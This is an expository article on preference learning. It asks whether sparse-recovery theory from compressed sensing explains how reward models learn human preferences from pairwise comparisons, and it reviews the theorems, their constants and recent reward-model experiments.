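# Can human preferences be recovered as sparse signals from pairwise comparisons?

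## Pairwise comparisons as one-bit measurements

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. The usual data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two items and picks the better one. AI companies collect such choices in bulk to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one of several components of current training, and as the main one for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

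People find comparisons easy, but Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, put the information in each one at no more than one bit, while the items may have thousands of properties that could matter. In compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, a few measurements are enough to recover a long list of unknown numbers if most of the numbers are zero. A later version of the theory uses only yes-or-no measurements. If people's preferences depend on only a few properties, a modest number of comparisons might reveal which ones. Some researchers think preferences are sparse in this sense, others think they vary along a few directions that each mix many properties, and others doubt both.

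### One comparison, written as a measurement

Lambert gives two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt answer uses 24 words to tell the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm answer uses 48 words, opens with sympathy, and suggests a single practice run and then rest. We can treat the choice between them mathematically by describing each answer with features (measurable properties) and subtracting one answer's features from the other's. In the table below, the lengths and counts come from the two answers, while the warmth scores and weights are illustrative.

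| Feature | Warm answer | Blunt answer | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in tens of words | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Warmth, from 0 to 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Separate pieces of advice | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulleted lines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The weights describe an imaginary person who likes warmth, dislikes length, mildly likes bullet points and does not care how many pieces of advice an answer contains. They form the weight vector θ, and the column of differences forms the feature difference x. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives θ·x = 1.2. Because the total is positive, this person should pick the warm answer. If it were negative, they should pick the blunt one.

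People are not perfectly consistent, so the full description of the reply y includes an error term ε:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(\theta \cdot x + \varepsilon)$$

Here y is +1 if the person prefers the warm answer and −1 if they prefer the blunt one. Whoever trains the model knows x, observes y and wants to estimate θ.

One reply narrows θ down very little. Leaving error aside, a vote for the warm answer shows only that 2.4 times the weight on length, plus 3 times the weight on warmth, minus the weight on advice, is greater than zero. That would be true of someone who loves long answers, or of someone who hates advice. The reply also gives no information about the weight on bullet points, since neither answer has any. In *Structured-signal recovery from single-bit measurements*, Plan describes such measurements geometrically. Each x defines a flat surface that cuts the space of possible vectors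 in two, and the sign shows which side the unknown vector is on. Learning θ takes enough cuts, at enough different angles, to leave only a small region.

Real annotators lean the other way on length. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly various traits are associated with being chosen in three collections of human comparisons. Greater verbosity has a strength between 0.16 and 0.34, and greater concision between −0.09 and −0.29. Politeness has a strength of about 0.15 in two of the collections and 0.01 in the third. These figures measure one trait at a time, so they are not entries of θ. If long answers also tend to be polite, only a joint fit can separate the two effects.

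### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model gives each item a score, called its reward, which is meant to be higher for items people prefer. In the linear case, an item's reward is θ times its features, and θ·x is the difference in reward between two items. Lambert describes a similar default design, in which a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and one added linear layer turns the model's final internal numbers into a single score. Those internal numbers are the features. There may be thousands of them, and none has a label such as "warmth". Yao and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, so only θ needs estimating. They say they assume this for simplicity, since in practice training can also change the features.

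Getting from a difference in reward to a probability takes an assumption about human error. The commonest is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For items a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b),

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

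The function on the right, the logistic function, turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and the example's difference of 1.2 into 77%. The sign formula above gives exactly these probabilities if ε follows a logistic distribution; a normal distribution gives the related Thurstone–Mosteller model. Training finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Any feature on which the two answers agree also cancels out. The model implies a consistent ranking of all items, which some preferences don't have. Fang and colleagues give the standard counterexample of rock–paper–scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the pattern of wins. They also show how restrictive the model is by counting parameters. A hundred items have 4,950 pairwise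 probabilities, and Bradley–Terry describes them all with 99 free parameters.

A fitted reward model still means something if people break the assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the standard training objective leads to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of mismatch between probability distributions. The meaning of the fitted θ therefore depends partly on which pairs the company chose to show people.

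### Compressed sensing, with numbers and then with signs

Suppose people could report θ·x as an exact number. Each report would be a linear equation in the d unknown entries of θ. Determining all the entries would take at least d equations. With fewer, infinitely many weight vectors would fit the reports equally well.

Compressed sensing adds the assumption that θ is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its d entries are nonzero. Bryan and Leise (2013), in *Making Do with Less*, explain the idea with 100 gold coins, three of them counterfeit and of the wrong weight. The unknown is a list of 100 deviations from the proper weight, 97 of which are zero. They weigh random subsets of the coins, including each coin with probability 1/2. Among all the lists of deviations that fit the results, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovered the exact deviations in 141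 of 1,000 simulated trials with 10 weighings, 787 with 15, 980 with 20, and all 1,000 with 25.

Recovery is possible because, with enough random weighings, almost certainly only one k-sparse list fits them all. If two different k-sparse lists fit, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and every weighing of it would give zero, which is very unlikely for such a sparse list. Finding the solution by trying every possible support (the set of positions that are not zero) would take far too long when d is large. Minimising the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, is a fast substitute that tends to produce exact zeros. In the coin problem, minimising the sum of squares instead spreads small deviations over most of the coins without singling any out.

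The field grew rapidly after papers in 2006 by Candès, Romberg and Tao and by Donoho. With suitable random measurements, the number required grows in proportion to k log(d/k), so it depends mostly on the number of entries that matter, k, and only weakly on the total number, d.

Comparisons, though, give the sign of θ·x without its size. Boufounos and Baraniuk (2008) introduced this version of the problem in *1-Bit compressive sensing*. They treated each sign as a constraint and searched for a sparse vector of length one that satisfied the constraints. They had to fix the length because signs cannot determine it. Liu, Gong and Xu (2018) observe in *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Greedy Algorithms* that multiplying the unknown vector by any positive number leaves every sign unchanged. The imaginary person's weights of −0.5, 0.8, 0 and 0.3 produce the same error-free choices as −5, 8, 0 and 3.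 At best, we can recover the direction of θ, meaning the weights relative to each other.

Requiring the solution to have length one also made it hard to find, because no known algorithm was guaranteed to do so in reasonable time. *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Linear Programming* (Plan and Vershynin, 2011) replaced this with a linear constraint, requiring the absolute values of the measurements to add up to a fixed total. The new constraint rules out the zero vector and makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The paper gave the first accuracy guarantee for a practical method, and the guarantee requires a number of random signs proportional to k log²(d/k).

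Human error restores some of the lost information about scale, because how often people choose against the sign depends on the length of θ. In the example, doubling every weight leaves the sign unchanged but raises the Bradley–Terry probability of the warm answer from 77% to 92%. Plan notes that the usual methods of sparse logistic regression recover both direction and length if the analyst knows the correct formula for the error. Ranking answers requires only the direction.

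### Counting the bits

Counting bits gives a sense of how many comparisons sparsity could save. Suppose only k = 10 of d = 1,000 features matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits. Each chosen feature can count for or against an answer, which adds 10 bits, for a total of 88. If all 1,000 features matter, the signs of their weights alone take 1,000 bits. Each reply gives at most one bit, so no method can reliably learn the features and their signs from fewer than 88 comparisons in the sparse case, or the signs from fewer than 1,000 in the dense case.

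Errors raise both figures. If each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others, information theory limits what it can carry to

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.12 bits, and dividing the two totals by it gives roughly 740 and 8,400 comparisons.

| Replies that are right | Bits per reply | Minimum, 10 of 1,000 features matter | Minimum, all 1,000 matter |
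|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 88 | 1,000 |
| 84% | 0.37 | 240 | 2,700 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 740 | 8,400 |
| 61% | 0.035 | 2,500 | 28,000 |

Nobody can observe how often annotators are right about a matter of preference, but we can estimate which row is realistic from how often they agree. If two people err independently and are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that annotators agreed about 73% of the time, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% for those who supplied the training data. Either rate implies that about 84% of replies are right. Agreement of nearly 80%, as in *TaP* (2025), implies 89%. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which implies 67%. So 70% looks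 pessimistic for ordinary comparisons of answers and about right for something as subjective as persuasiveness.

The conversion underestimates error when annotators share a bias, because two people who both favor longer answers will agree even when the longer answer is worse. Direct estimates of error also vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 3.6% in one public dataset, HelpSteer, and at 39% in another, HH-RLHF (the bottom row of the table). A gap that wide probably reflects genuine disagreement between people as well as mistakes. The error rate also varies from pair to pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, since the choice is close to a coin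 flip when the difference in reward is small.

Each error rate multiplies both minimums by the same factor, so the sparse case keeps its elevenfold advantage in every row. The sparse total grows slowly as irrelevant features are added. If only ten features matter, going from a thousand features to a million raises it from 88 bits to 188.

These are lower bounds, and a real method will need more comparisons. The count covers only which weights are nonzero and their signs, not their relative sizes. It also assumes that every comparison is perfectly chosen, so that its answer can't be guessed from the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues ran simulations at this size, d = 1,000 and k = 10, with between 50 and 2,000 error-free sign measurements, a range that runs from below the lower bound to more than twenty times the bound.

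### Four meanings of "sparse"

People who call preferences sparse or simple may mean that few weights are nonzero, that few features are active in any one pair, that the preferences lie along few underlying directions, or that they have a short description. The recovery theorems of compressed sensing require that few weights in θ are nonzero, or at least that a few are large and the rest are close to zero.

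Yao and colleagues use that meaning. Their example is a phone buyer who cares about price, camera quality and interface design, but hardly at all about other features, such as the place of manufacture. This buyer's θ is nearly all zeros, whichever two phones are being compared.

A person's preferences can depend on many features even if only a few are active in each pair. Sparse preferences and sparse pairs are easy to confuse, partly because a popular tool is called a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features drawn from a larger list. The one in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) has 32 features and allows at most four to be active for any pair of answers. But different pairs activate different features, and a person may well have a nonzero weight on all 32. The zeros are in the measurement x rather than in the weights θ, and they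 can slow learning. If only four of 1,000 features differ in each pair, it takes at least 250 comparisons to involve every weight once.

Preferences can also be simple because they vary along only a few underlying directions, which is different from being sparse. Suppose people differ only in how far they favour thoroughness over brevity, and this one taste shifts all 1,000 weights a little. A single number then describes each person, yet no weight is zero. Plan discusses this kind of structure using US senators' voting records, where one can fill in missing votes by assuming that the table of votes has low rank. Low-rank recovery has its own theorems, but applying it to preferences requires either knowing the directions beforehand or learning them from many people's choices.

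A short description is the loosest of the four. "Weight every feature equally" takes four words and makes all 1,000 weights nonzero. "Prefer the shorter answer unless the user asked for code" is also brief, but no single weight on length can express it, because the weight has to change with the prompt. By the bit count, any preference with a short description could in principle be identified from few comparisons, sparse or not, but counting the possibilities doesn't provide a way to search through them. The fast methods of compressed sensing work by pushing weights to zero, and a θ with 1,000 equal nonzero entries has no zeros.

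## The case that sparse recovery theory applies to reward learning

Counting bits gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons, but it doesn't account for randomness in people's answers or limits on computing time. Yao and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that sparsity can help reward learning when both are present. They assume that θ is sparse in the Bradley–Terry model and prove that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate as in sparse regression, although observing choices instead of noisy numbers changes the constants.

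### The sparse random utility model

A random utility model has the same form as Bradley–Terry but lets other functions F take the place of the logistic one. The sparse version is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = F\left(\frac{\theta \cdot x}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \theta \text{ having at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

The number σ sets how erratic people are. As it approaches zero, the choice approaches the error-free sign of θ·x.

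The theorems also assume that θ has length at most B and that every feature difference has length at most L, so no reward difference exceeds BL. Over that range, −log F must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, 2γ. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models both satisfy this condition, called strong log-concavity. It matters because nearly certain choices carry little information about the size of a reward difference. A 99.9% win rate is hard to tell from a 99.99% one, because we almost always see the better answer win in both cases.

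Yao and colleagues measure the error of an estimate θ̂ by

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta - \theta)\cdot x_i\big)^2$$

This is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward difference, taken over the pairs that people actually compared.

### The price of not knowing which features matter

Without sparsity, maximum likelihood, the usual training method, has an error E proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for reward models whose features stay fixed while the last layer is trained. No method can improve on d/n in the worst case, so doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed to reach the same error.

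If at most k weights are nonzero, the minimax rate falls to the order of (k/n) log(d/k). This is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for the worst-case θ.

The upper bound comes from the ℓ0-constrained estimator, named for the ℓ0 norm, which counts a vector's nonzero entries. It fits weights on every set of k features and keeps the set that makes the replies most probable. The resulting vector fits the replies at least as well as the true θ does. Because the loss is curved, a vector far from θ can fit that well only if the replies happen to contain strong chance patterns in its favour. On any one set of 2k features, which is enough to hold the nonzero entries of both vectors, chance patterns allow an error of about k/n. But the estimator chooses its set after seeing the replies, so the proof has to rule out a lucky fit on every set it could have chosen. There are at most (ed/k)^k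 such sets, and allowing for all of them adds the logarithm of that number, roughly k log(d/k), to the numerator, where it is the dominant term.

The lower bound uses weight vectors that are easy to confuse. A combinatorial lemma supplies at least (1 + d/2k)^(k/8) vectors with k nonzero entries each, any two of which differ in at least k/2 places. Yao and colleagues shrink these vectors until n replies generated by one look much like n replies generated by another. Any method will then often pick the wrong vector, and the resulting error is again of order (k/n) log(d/k). The logarithm comes from counting the possible sets of features, as do the 78 bits needed to choose 10 features out of 1,000. But each reply provides far less than one bit here, because the weight vectors being compared are nearly equal.

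The proof of the lower bound has a gap. It rotates the vectors to match the correlations in the data, but the rotated vectors are generally not sparse unless the features are uncorrelated. If the features are only mildly correlated, using the unrotated vectors fixes the proof and gives the same rate with a worse constant. The lower bound also depends on the rank of the data, which can't exceed the number of comparisons, n, so its dependence on d matches that of the upper bound only when n is at least d.

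The last layer of the language model Llama-3.2-1B receives d = 2,048 features. If k = 92 of them matter, then k log(d/k) is 92 × 3.10, or about 285. If the same constant multiplied both rates, the sparse method would need about a seventh as many comparisons for the same error.

### A penalty in place of a search

The ℓ0 estimator is a benchmark that nobody can run at this size, since there are more than 10¹⁶¹ ways to choose 92 features from 2,048. The practical substitute adds an ℓ1 penalty to the loss:

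$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \Big[\text{average loss}(\theta) + \beta \sum_j |\theta_j|\Big]$$

A weight moves away from zero only if that improves the fit by more than β per unit of weight. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it, and the analyst doesn't need to know k. In theory β should be proportional to √(log d / n), which puts it just above the strongest chance association between any of the d features and the random part of the replies.

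With that choice, and no further condition on the comparisons, Yao and colleagues prove what they call the slow rate:

$$E \lesssim \Big(\sum_j |\theta_j|\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

If θ has length one and k nonzero entries, its absolute weights sum to at most √k, so the error is of order √(k log d / n). But the theorem requires only that this sum be bounded, and a θ with no zeros can meet that requirement. For example, 2,048 weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, scaled to length one, sum to 6.4, while 92 equal nonzero weights scaled to the same length sum to 9.6. The slow rate therefore gives a better guarantee for the vector without zeros. So success with an ℓ1 penalty is not by itself evidence that most weights are zero.

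The slow rate is most useful when data are scarce. In the running example, ignoring constants, it is smaller than the dense rate of 2,048/n only up to about 6,000 comparisons.

A faster rate, (k/n) log d, holds if the data satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires every weight vector concentrated on k features to have an average squared prediction over the compared pairs of at least half its squared length. A vector is concentrated on k features if the absolute weights on all the other features sum to at most three times the sum of those on the k. When β is large enough, the error of the ℓ1 estimate is always concentrated in this way, so a small prediction error implies a small error in θ. In the running example, k log d is about 700, so the improvement over the dense rate shrinks from sevenfold to about threefold.

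Real comparisons may well fail this condition. The printed proof assumes a stronger one, called incoherence, under which no two features may have a correlation above 1/(32k), or 0.00034 for k = 92. Even independent features show chance correlations of about 1/√n across n comparisons, which fall to 0.00034 only when n reaches nearly nine million.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Suppose that an answer's length is always exactly proportional to its number of bulleted lines. A fit could put all the weight on length, all of it on bulleted lines, or any mixture, and it would predict every compared pair equally well. All these fits would have the same E, although they imply different things about what people value. If the two features are nearly proportional, the data favour one θ only slightly.

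Most of the theorems bound E but do not resolve this ambiguity. Only the fast rate for the ℓ1 penalty also bounds the squared distance between θ̂ and θ.

| Method | Error on compared pairs | Squared error in θ | Condition on the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no sparsity | d/n | no guarantee | bounded features |
| ℓ0 constraint | (k/n) log(d/k) | no guarantee | any 2k features linearly independent |
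| ℓ1 penalty, slow rate | √(k log d / n) | no guarantee | bounded features |
| ℓ1 penalty, fast rate | (k/n) log d | (k/n) log d | restricted eigenvalue condition |

A small E is enough for a company that only wants to predict choices on similar pairs. It is not enough for training a chatbot on the reward model, because training moves the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike those people compared. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which the answer that maximum likelihood scores highest has an expected reward at least 0.1 below that of the best answer, however many comparisons there are. They propose pessimism, which discounts answers that the data cover poorly. With pessimism, the shortfall in the same example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

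### What the constants do to the guarantee

A rate describes how the error changes with n, k and d. To find out how large the error is, we need the constants. For the Bradley–Terry model with B = L = σ = 1, Yao and colleagues give γ = 0.10 and ω = 0.73, where ω is the steepest slope of log F. Their bound for the ℓ0 estimator, without a small term for the confidence level, becomes

$$E \le \frac{24\,\omega^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n} = 1{,}279 \times \frac{285}{n} \approx \frac{365{,}000}{n}$$

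Since θ and θ̂ both have length at most one, E is at most 4. The theorem's bound drops below 4 only after about 91,000 comparisons. Guessing that every weight is zero gives an error of at most 1, and the bound improves on that only after about 365,000 comparisons. One of the datasets in the paper's experiments, rm-static, has 76,300 comparisons in total, which is too few for the theorem to improve on the limit of 4 for a problem of this size.

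The slow-rate bound is somewhat better here. At 95% confidence it falls below 4 after about 28,000 comparisons, and it stays tighter than the ℓ0 bound until roughly 300,000. The lower bound is about 0.7/n, with its constant recomputed from the paper's definition. The ℓ0 bound is therefore about half a million times the lower bound, even though both shrink at the same rate. The actual error could lie anywhere between them, and simulations are a better guide to its size.

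The fast rate's constants are a deeper problem. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires each feature's average squared difference to be at least 1/2, so with 2,048 features L must be at least 32, not 1. If B and σ stay at 1, the bound must then cover a reward difference of 32, where the logistic curve is almost flat and γ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound divides by γ², which multiplies it by about 3 × 10²⁸.

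The impossible constants come partly from planning for the worst conceivable pair. When a feature difference of length 32 is spread over 2,048 features, θ·x is typically around 1. *Learning sparse generalized linear models with binary outcomes via iterative hard thresholding* (Matsumoto and Mazumdar, 2025) avoids these constants by averaging over feature differences, under the idealised assumption that they follow independent normal distributions. For a Bradley–Terry model with moderate error, Matsumoto and Mazumdar prove that a practical algorithm gets within distance ε of θ using a number of comparisons proportional to k/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is the sparse rate again, now for recovering θ itself.

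### When the replies contain no errors

The same algorithm, called normalized binary iterative hard thresholding, has a longer history in one-bit compressed sensing. It starts from a random k-sparse vector of length one. Each round has three steps:

1. Predict all n replies with the current vector, and for each wrong prediction add a small multiple of x, with the sign of the true reply.
2. Keep the k largest entries in absolute value and set the others to zero.
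3. Rescale the vector to length one.

Jacques, Laska, Boufounos and Baraniuk showed in 2013 that no method can make the distance between θ̂ and θ fall faster than k/n. Binary iterative hard thresholding seemed to reach that rate in simulations, but a proof took years. *NBIHT* (Friedlander, Jeong and colleagues, 2020) proved that the algorithm's error falls as 1/n, but its error bound grew much faster with k than the lower bound does, and its theorem applied only above 24⁴⁸ measurements, a number with 67 digits. *Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding Converges with Optimal Number of Measurements* (Matsumoto and Mazumdar, 2022) removed that requirement and matched k/n up to logarithmic factors. The constants are still large. For 92 nonzero weights out of 2,048 and a distance of 0.1, the theorem requires about 500 million error-free comparisons.

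The k/n rate here is for distance, while the rates of Yao and colleagues are for squared error. Ten times as many comparisons reduce the estimate's distance from θ tenfold if all the replies are correct, but only about 3.2-fold if some are wrong. When replies are always correct, each one rules out everything on one side of a surface, and with more replies the nearest surfaces get closer to θ on both sides. If a reply may be wrong, it can't rule out either side, so the method has to average over many replies.

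Human replies fall in the slower case. In the 2025 analysis, the advantage of error-free data appears only when the logistic curve is steep compared with 1/ε. If feature differences were normally distributed, an annotator who is right 84% of the time would correspond to a steepness of about 3, which is too low to give that advantage for any precise estimate. For the Bradley–Terry model, the algorithm still needs the fewest comparisons possible at every error level, up to logarithmic factors. It requires a value for k but not the formula for the error.

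### Finding exactly which features matter

An estimate can be close to θ and still include irrelevant features or miss weak ones. The number of measurements needed to recover the support depends on how strong a guarantee we want. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* (2025) collects the known limits for error-free signs. A single set of measurements that works for every k-sparse vector must contain on the order of k² measurements, up to logarithmic factors. If a small fraction ε of the support may be wrong, k/ε measurements are enough. If the scheme may fail on a vanishing fraction of vectors, k log k log d are enough, and the paper gives a method that also decodes the support very quickly.

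These results assume that the experimenter designs every measurement. The methods isolate one relevant feature at a time, which for preferences would mean writing pairs of answers that differ only in chosen ways. They also detect a zero weight by using the convention that the sign of zero is plus, so a feature and its negative give the same reply. A person with no preference, however, is more likely to choose at random. For k = 92, k² is 8,464, so testing each of the 2,048 features separately would take fewer measurements.

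Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, prove a result for data that contain errors and that nobody designed. Their model gives each item a value of its own in addition to the part its features explain. In a horse race, for example, a horse's score is its general ability plus the weighted effects of the jockey, the draw and other conditions. For pairs, this is a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term. They put an ℓ1 penalty on the feature weights only. With J items, n comparisons and k relevant features out of d, the distance between the estimated and true feature weights is at most of order

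$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log(J+d)}{n}},\; \frac{\sqrt{k}\,J D}{n}\right\}$$

where D is smaller when the comparisons connect the items better. The left-hand term is the usual sparse rate, and the other is the cost of estimating J separate item values.

With high probability the method also excludes every irrelevant feature. To keep every relevant one, it needs each nonzero weight to exceed a constant times the error bound above (a minimum-signal condition). Such a condition is hard to avoid, because a weight much smaller than the error is hard to distinguish from zero. The theorem also assumes that the absolute weights have a bounded sum, so with k relevant features the smallest nonzero weight can be at most of order 1/k. Together, these requirements mean that n must grow at least as fast as k³ log(J + d).

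Their simulations show the same asymmetry between including and excluding features. They used 1,000 features (30 or 50 of which mattered), 100 to 500 items, and about 4,900 to 60,000 comparisons. The method almost never included an irrelevant feature. The chance of finding the exact set of relevant features rose sharply from near zero to near one as the true weights grew, and the rise came at smaller weights when there were more items and comparisons.

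The theorem requires n to be far larger than Jk, so an average item has to appear in many more than k comparisons. It therefore suits items such as horses, tennis players or whole chatbots, which take part in many contests. In RLHF, an individual answer may appear in only one comparison. The separate item values must then be dropped, which leaves the ordinary sparse model and the rate √(k log d / n).

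### Experiments with an ℓ1 penalty

Yao and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated data that satisfy their model. They drew sparse weight vectors over 100 features, generated replies from the Bradley–Terry formula and repeated each setting 20 times. The ℓ1 estimate had lower error than maximum likelihood. Its advantage grew as θ became sparser and was largest when comparisons were few. They also searched for the best β for n from 10 to 100,000 and found that it shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts. The search used σ = 0.1, at which about 87% of replies agree with the sign of θ·x. That is close to the 84% inferred from agreement between annotators, so the noise level, at least, is realistic.

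They then trained reward models on two public collections of comparisons: rm-static, which has machine-written answers, and SHP, which has human-written ones. In the experiment closest to the theory, they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the 2,048 weights of its last layer. They set β to 0.5/√n without tuning it. Accuracy on unseen pairs was at least 3% higher with the penalty, and the penalised model was ahead at every sample size they tried on both datasets.

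This is encouraging for penalties in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because Yao and colleagues compared the ℓ1 penalty only with no penalty. The experiment used between 800 and 3,200 pairwise comparisons. With so little data and 2,048 features, some weight vector will fit almost any set of replies perfectly, even random ones, so an unpenalised fit can learn a lot of noise. Many ways of shrinking the weights might help. A ridge penalty would be the natural test, because it penalises the sum of squared weights and so shrinks them without setting any to zero.

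The horse-racing results of Liu and colleagues, who used 1,114 Hong Kong races and 2,879 candidate features, raise a similar question. Their ℓ1 method picked the winner in 19.2% of test races, compared with 16.6% for a model using only the horses' abilities and 16.2% for a model with all the features. These percentages fit a test set of 229 races, which would mean 44, 38 and 37 correct picks, and a gap of six or seven races could easily be luck.

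Yao and colleagues also trained entire language models, still applying the ℓ1 penalty only to the last layer. For both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, they fitted a smooth curve to accuracy on rm-static at different values of β, and it peaked 0.9% above the baseline. They later added Llama-3.2-3B and the SHP dataset. The table shows the percentage of unseen pairs on which each model scored the chosen answer higher.

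| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains are small but consistent, between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The penalised columns show the best of 13 values of β, which somewhat overstates the gains, although on rm-static the penalised models beat the baseline over a wide range of values. These gains are weaker evidence about sparsity than those with a frozen model, because the features can now change. If the language model doubles its features and the last layer halves its weights, the ℓ1 penalty falls by half, but the predictions stay the same and each feature contributes as much to them as before.

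In the frozen experiments on rm-static, the penalty left about 4.5% of the 2,048 weights nonzero with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 weights. On SHP the share rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty selects a small and informative subset of features. The results do show that a small subset can predict better than an unpenalised fit of all the features, but they don't show that the remaining weights are truly zero. An ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to zero whether or not their true values are zero, and when several features carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the rest.

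The increase is hard to interpret because the penalty changed too. Under the rule 0.5/√n, β halved between 800 and 3,200 comparisons, so weaker associations could produce nonzero weights. The typical size of chance associations also halves when n quadruples, so noise alone would have left the share of nonzero weights roughly constant. The extra weights therefore probably reflect real associations that were too weak to detect at 800 comparisons. It could be that a few hundred features matter and some have small weights, or that nearly all of them matter a little. Running the same rule on all 76,300 comparisons in rm-static would help separate these possibilities, because the number of nonzero weights should level off if only a few hundred features matter and keep rising if nearly all do.

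## The evidence that a few features explain people's choices

The features that Yao and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty kept have no names. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead looked for features that people can name and then checked which of them predict choices in seven collections of comparisons. With 32 features per collection, about four of them active in any one pair, they recovered most of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. This is probably the best evidence for sparsity in real preference data, although much of it concerns how answers differ rather than how people weigh the differences.

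### From answers to named features

The first step of the method doesn't use people's choices. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a difference that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does. Each collection has its own autoencoder.

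To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the answers. A second language model uses the description to judge 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if those judgments correlate with the feature's values, and 160 of the 224 features passed this test. Typical descriptions are "refuses user's request" and "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options".

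The method uses people's choices only in its last step, where a logistic regression for each named feature predicts them from that feature and the difference in length between the two answers. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, meaning how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature, with length held constant.

A preference is measurable in a collection of comparisons if the two answers differ on the relevant feature often enough for people's choices to reveal something about it. It is expressed if the feature predicts those choices. In the linear model, measurable preferences depend on the feature differences x, and expressed preferences also depend on the weights θ.

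A short list of predictive features may mean only that the answers people compared differed in few ways. Two of the collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ in content, such as whether they stress tradition or the environment. People in the PRISM study may have cared just as much about the environment, but their choices could hardly show it.

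### How much the 32 features predict

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 32 features on the remaining comparisons and measured its accuracy by AUC. AUC is the chance that the model gives the first answer better odds in a randomly chosen comparison that it won than in one that it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

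The table compares the 32 features with a logistic regression on all 1,536 embedding differences and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare chatbots, and preferences in the Reddit collection are inferred from upvotes.

| Collection | Reward model | All embedding numbers | 32 features | Share of reward model's gain |
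|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
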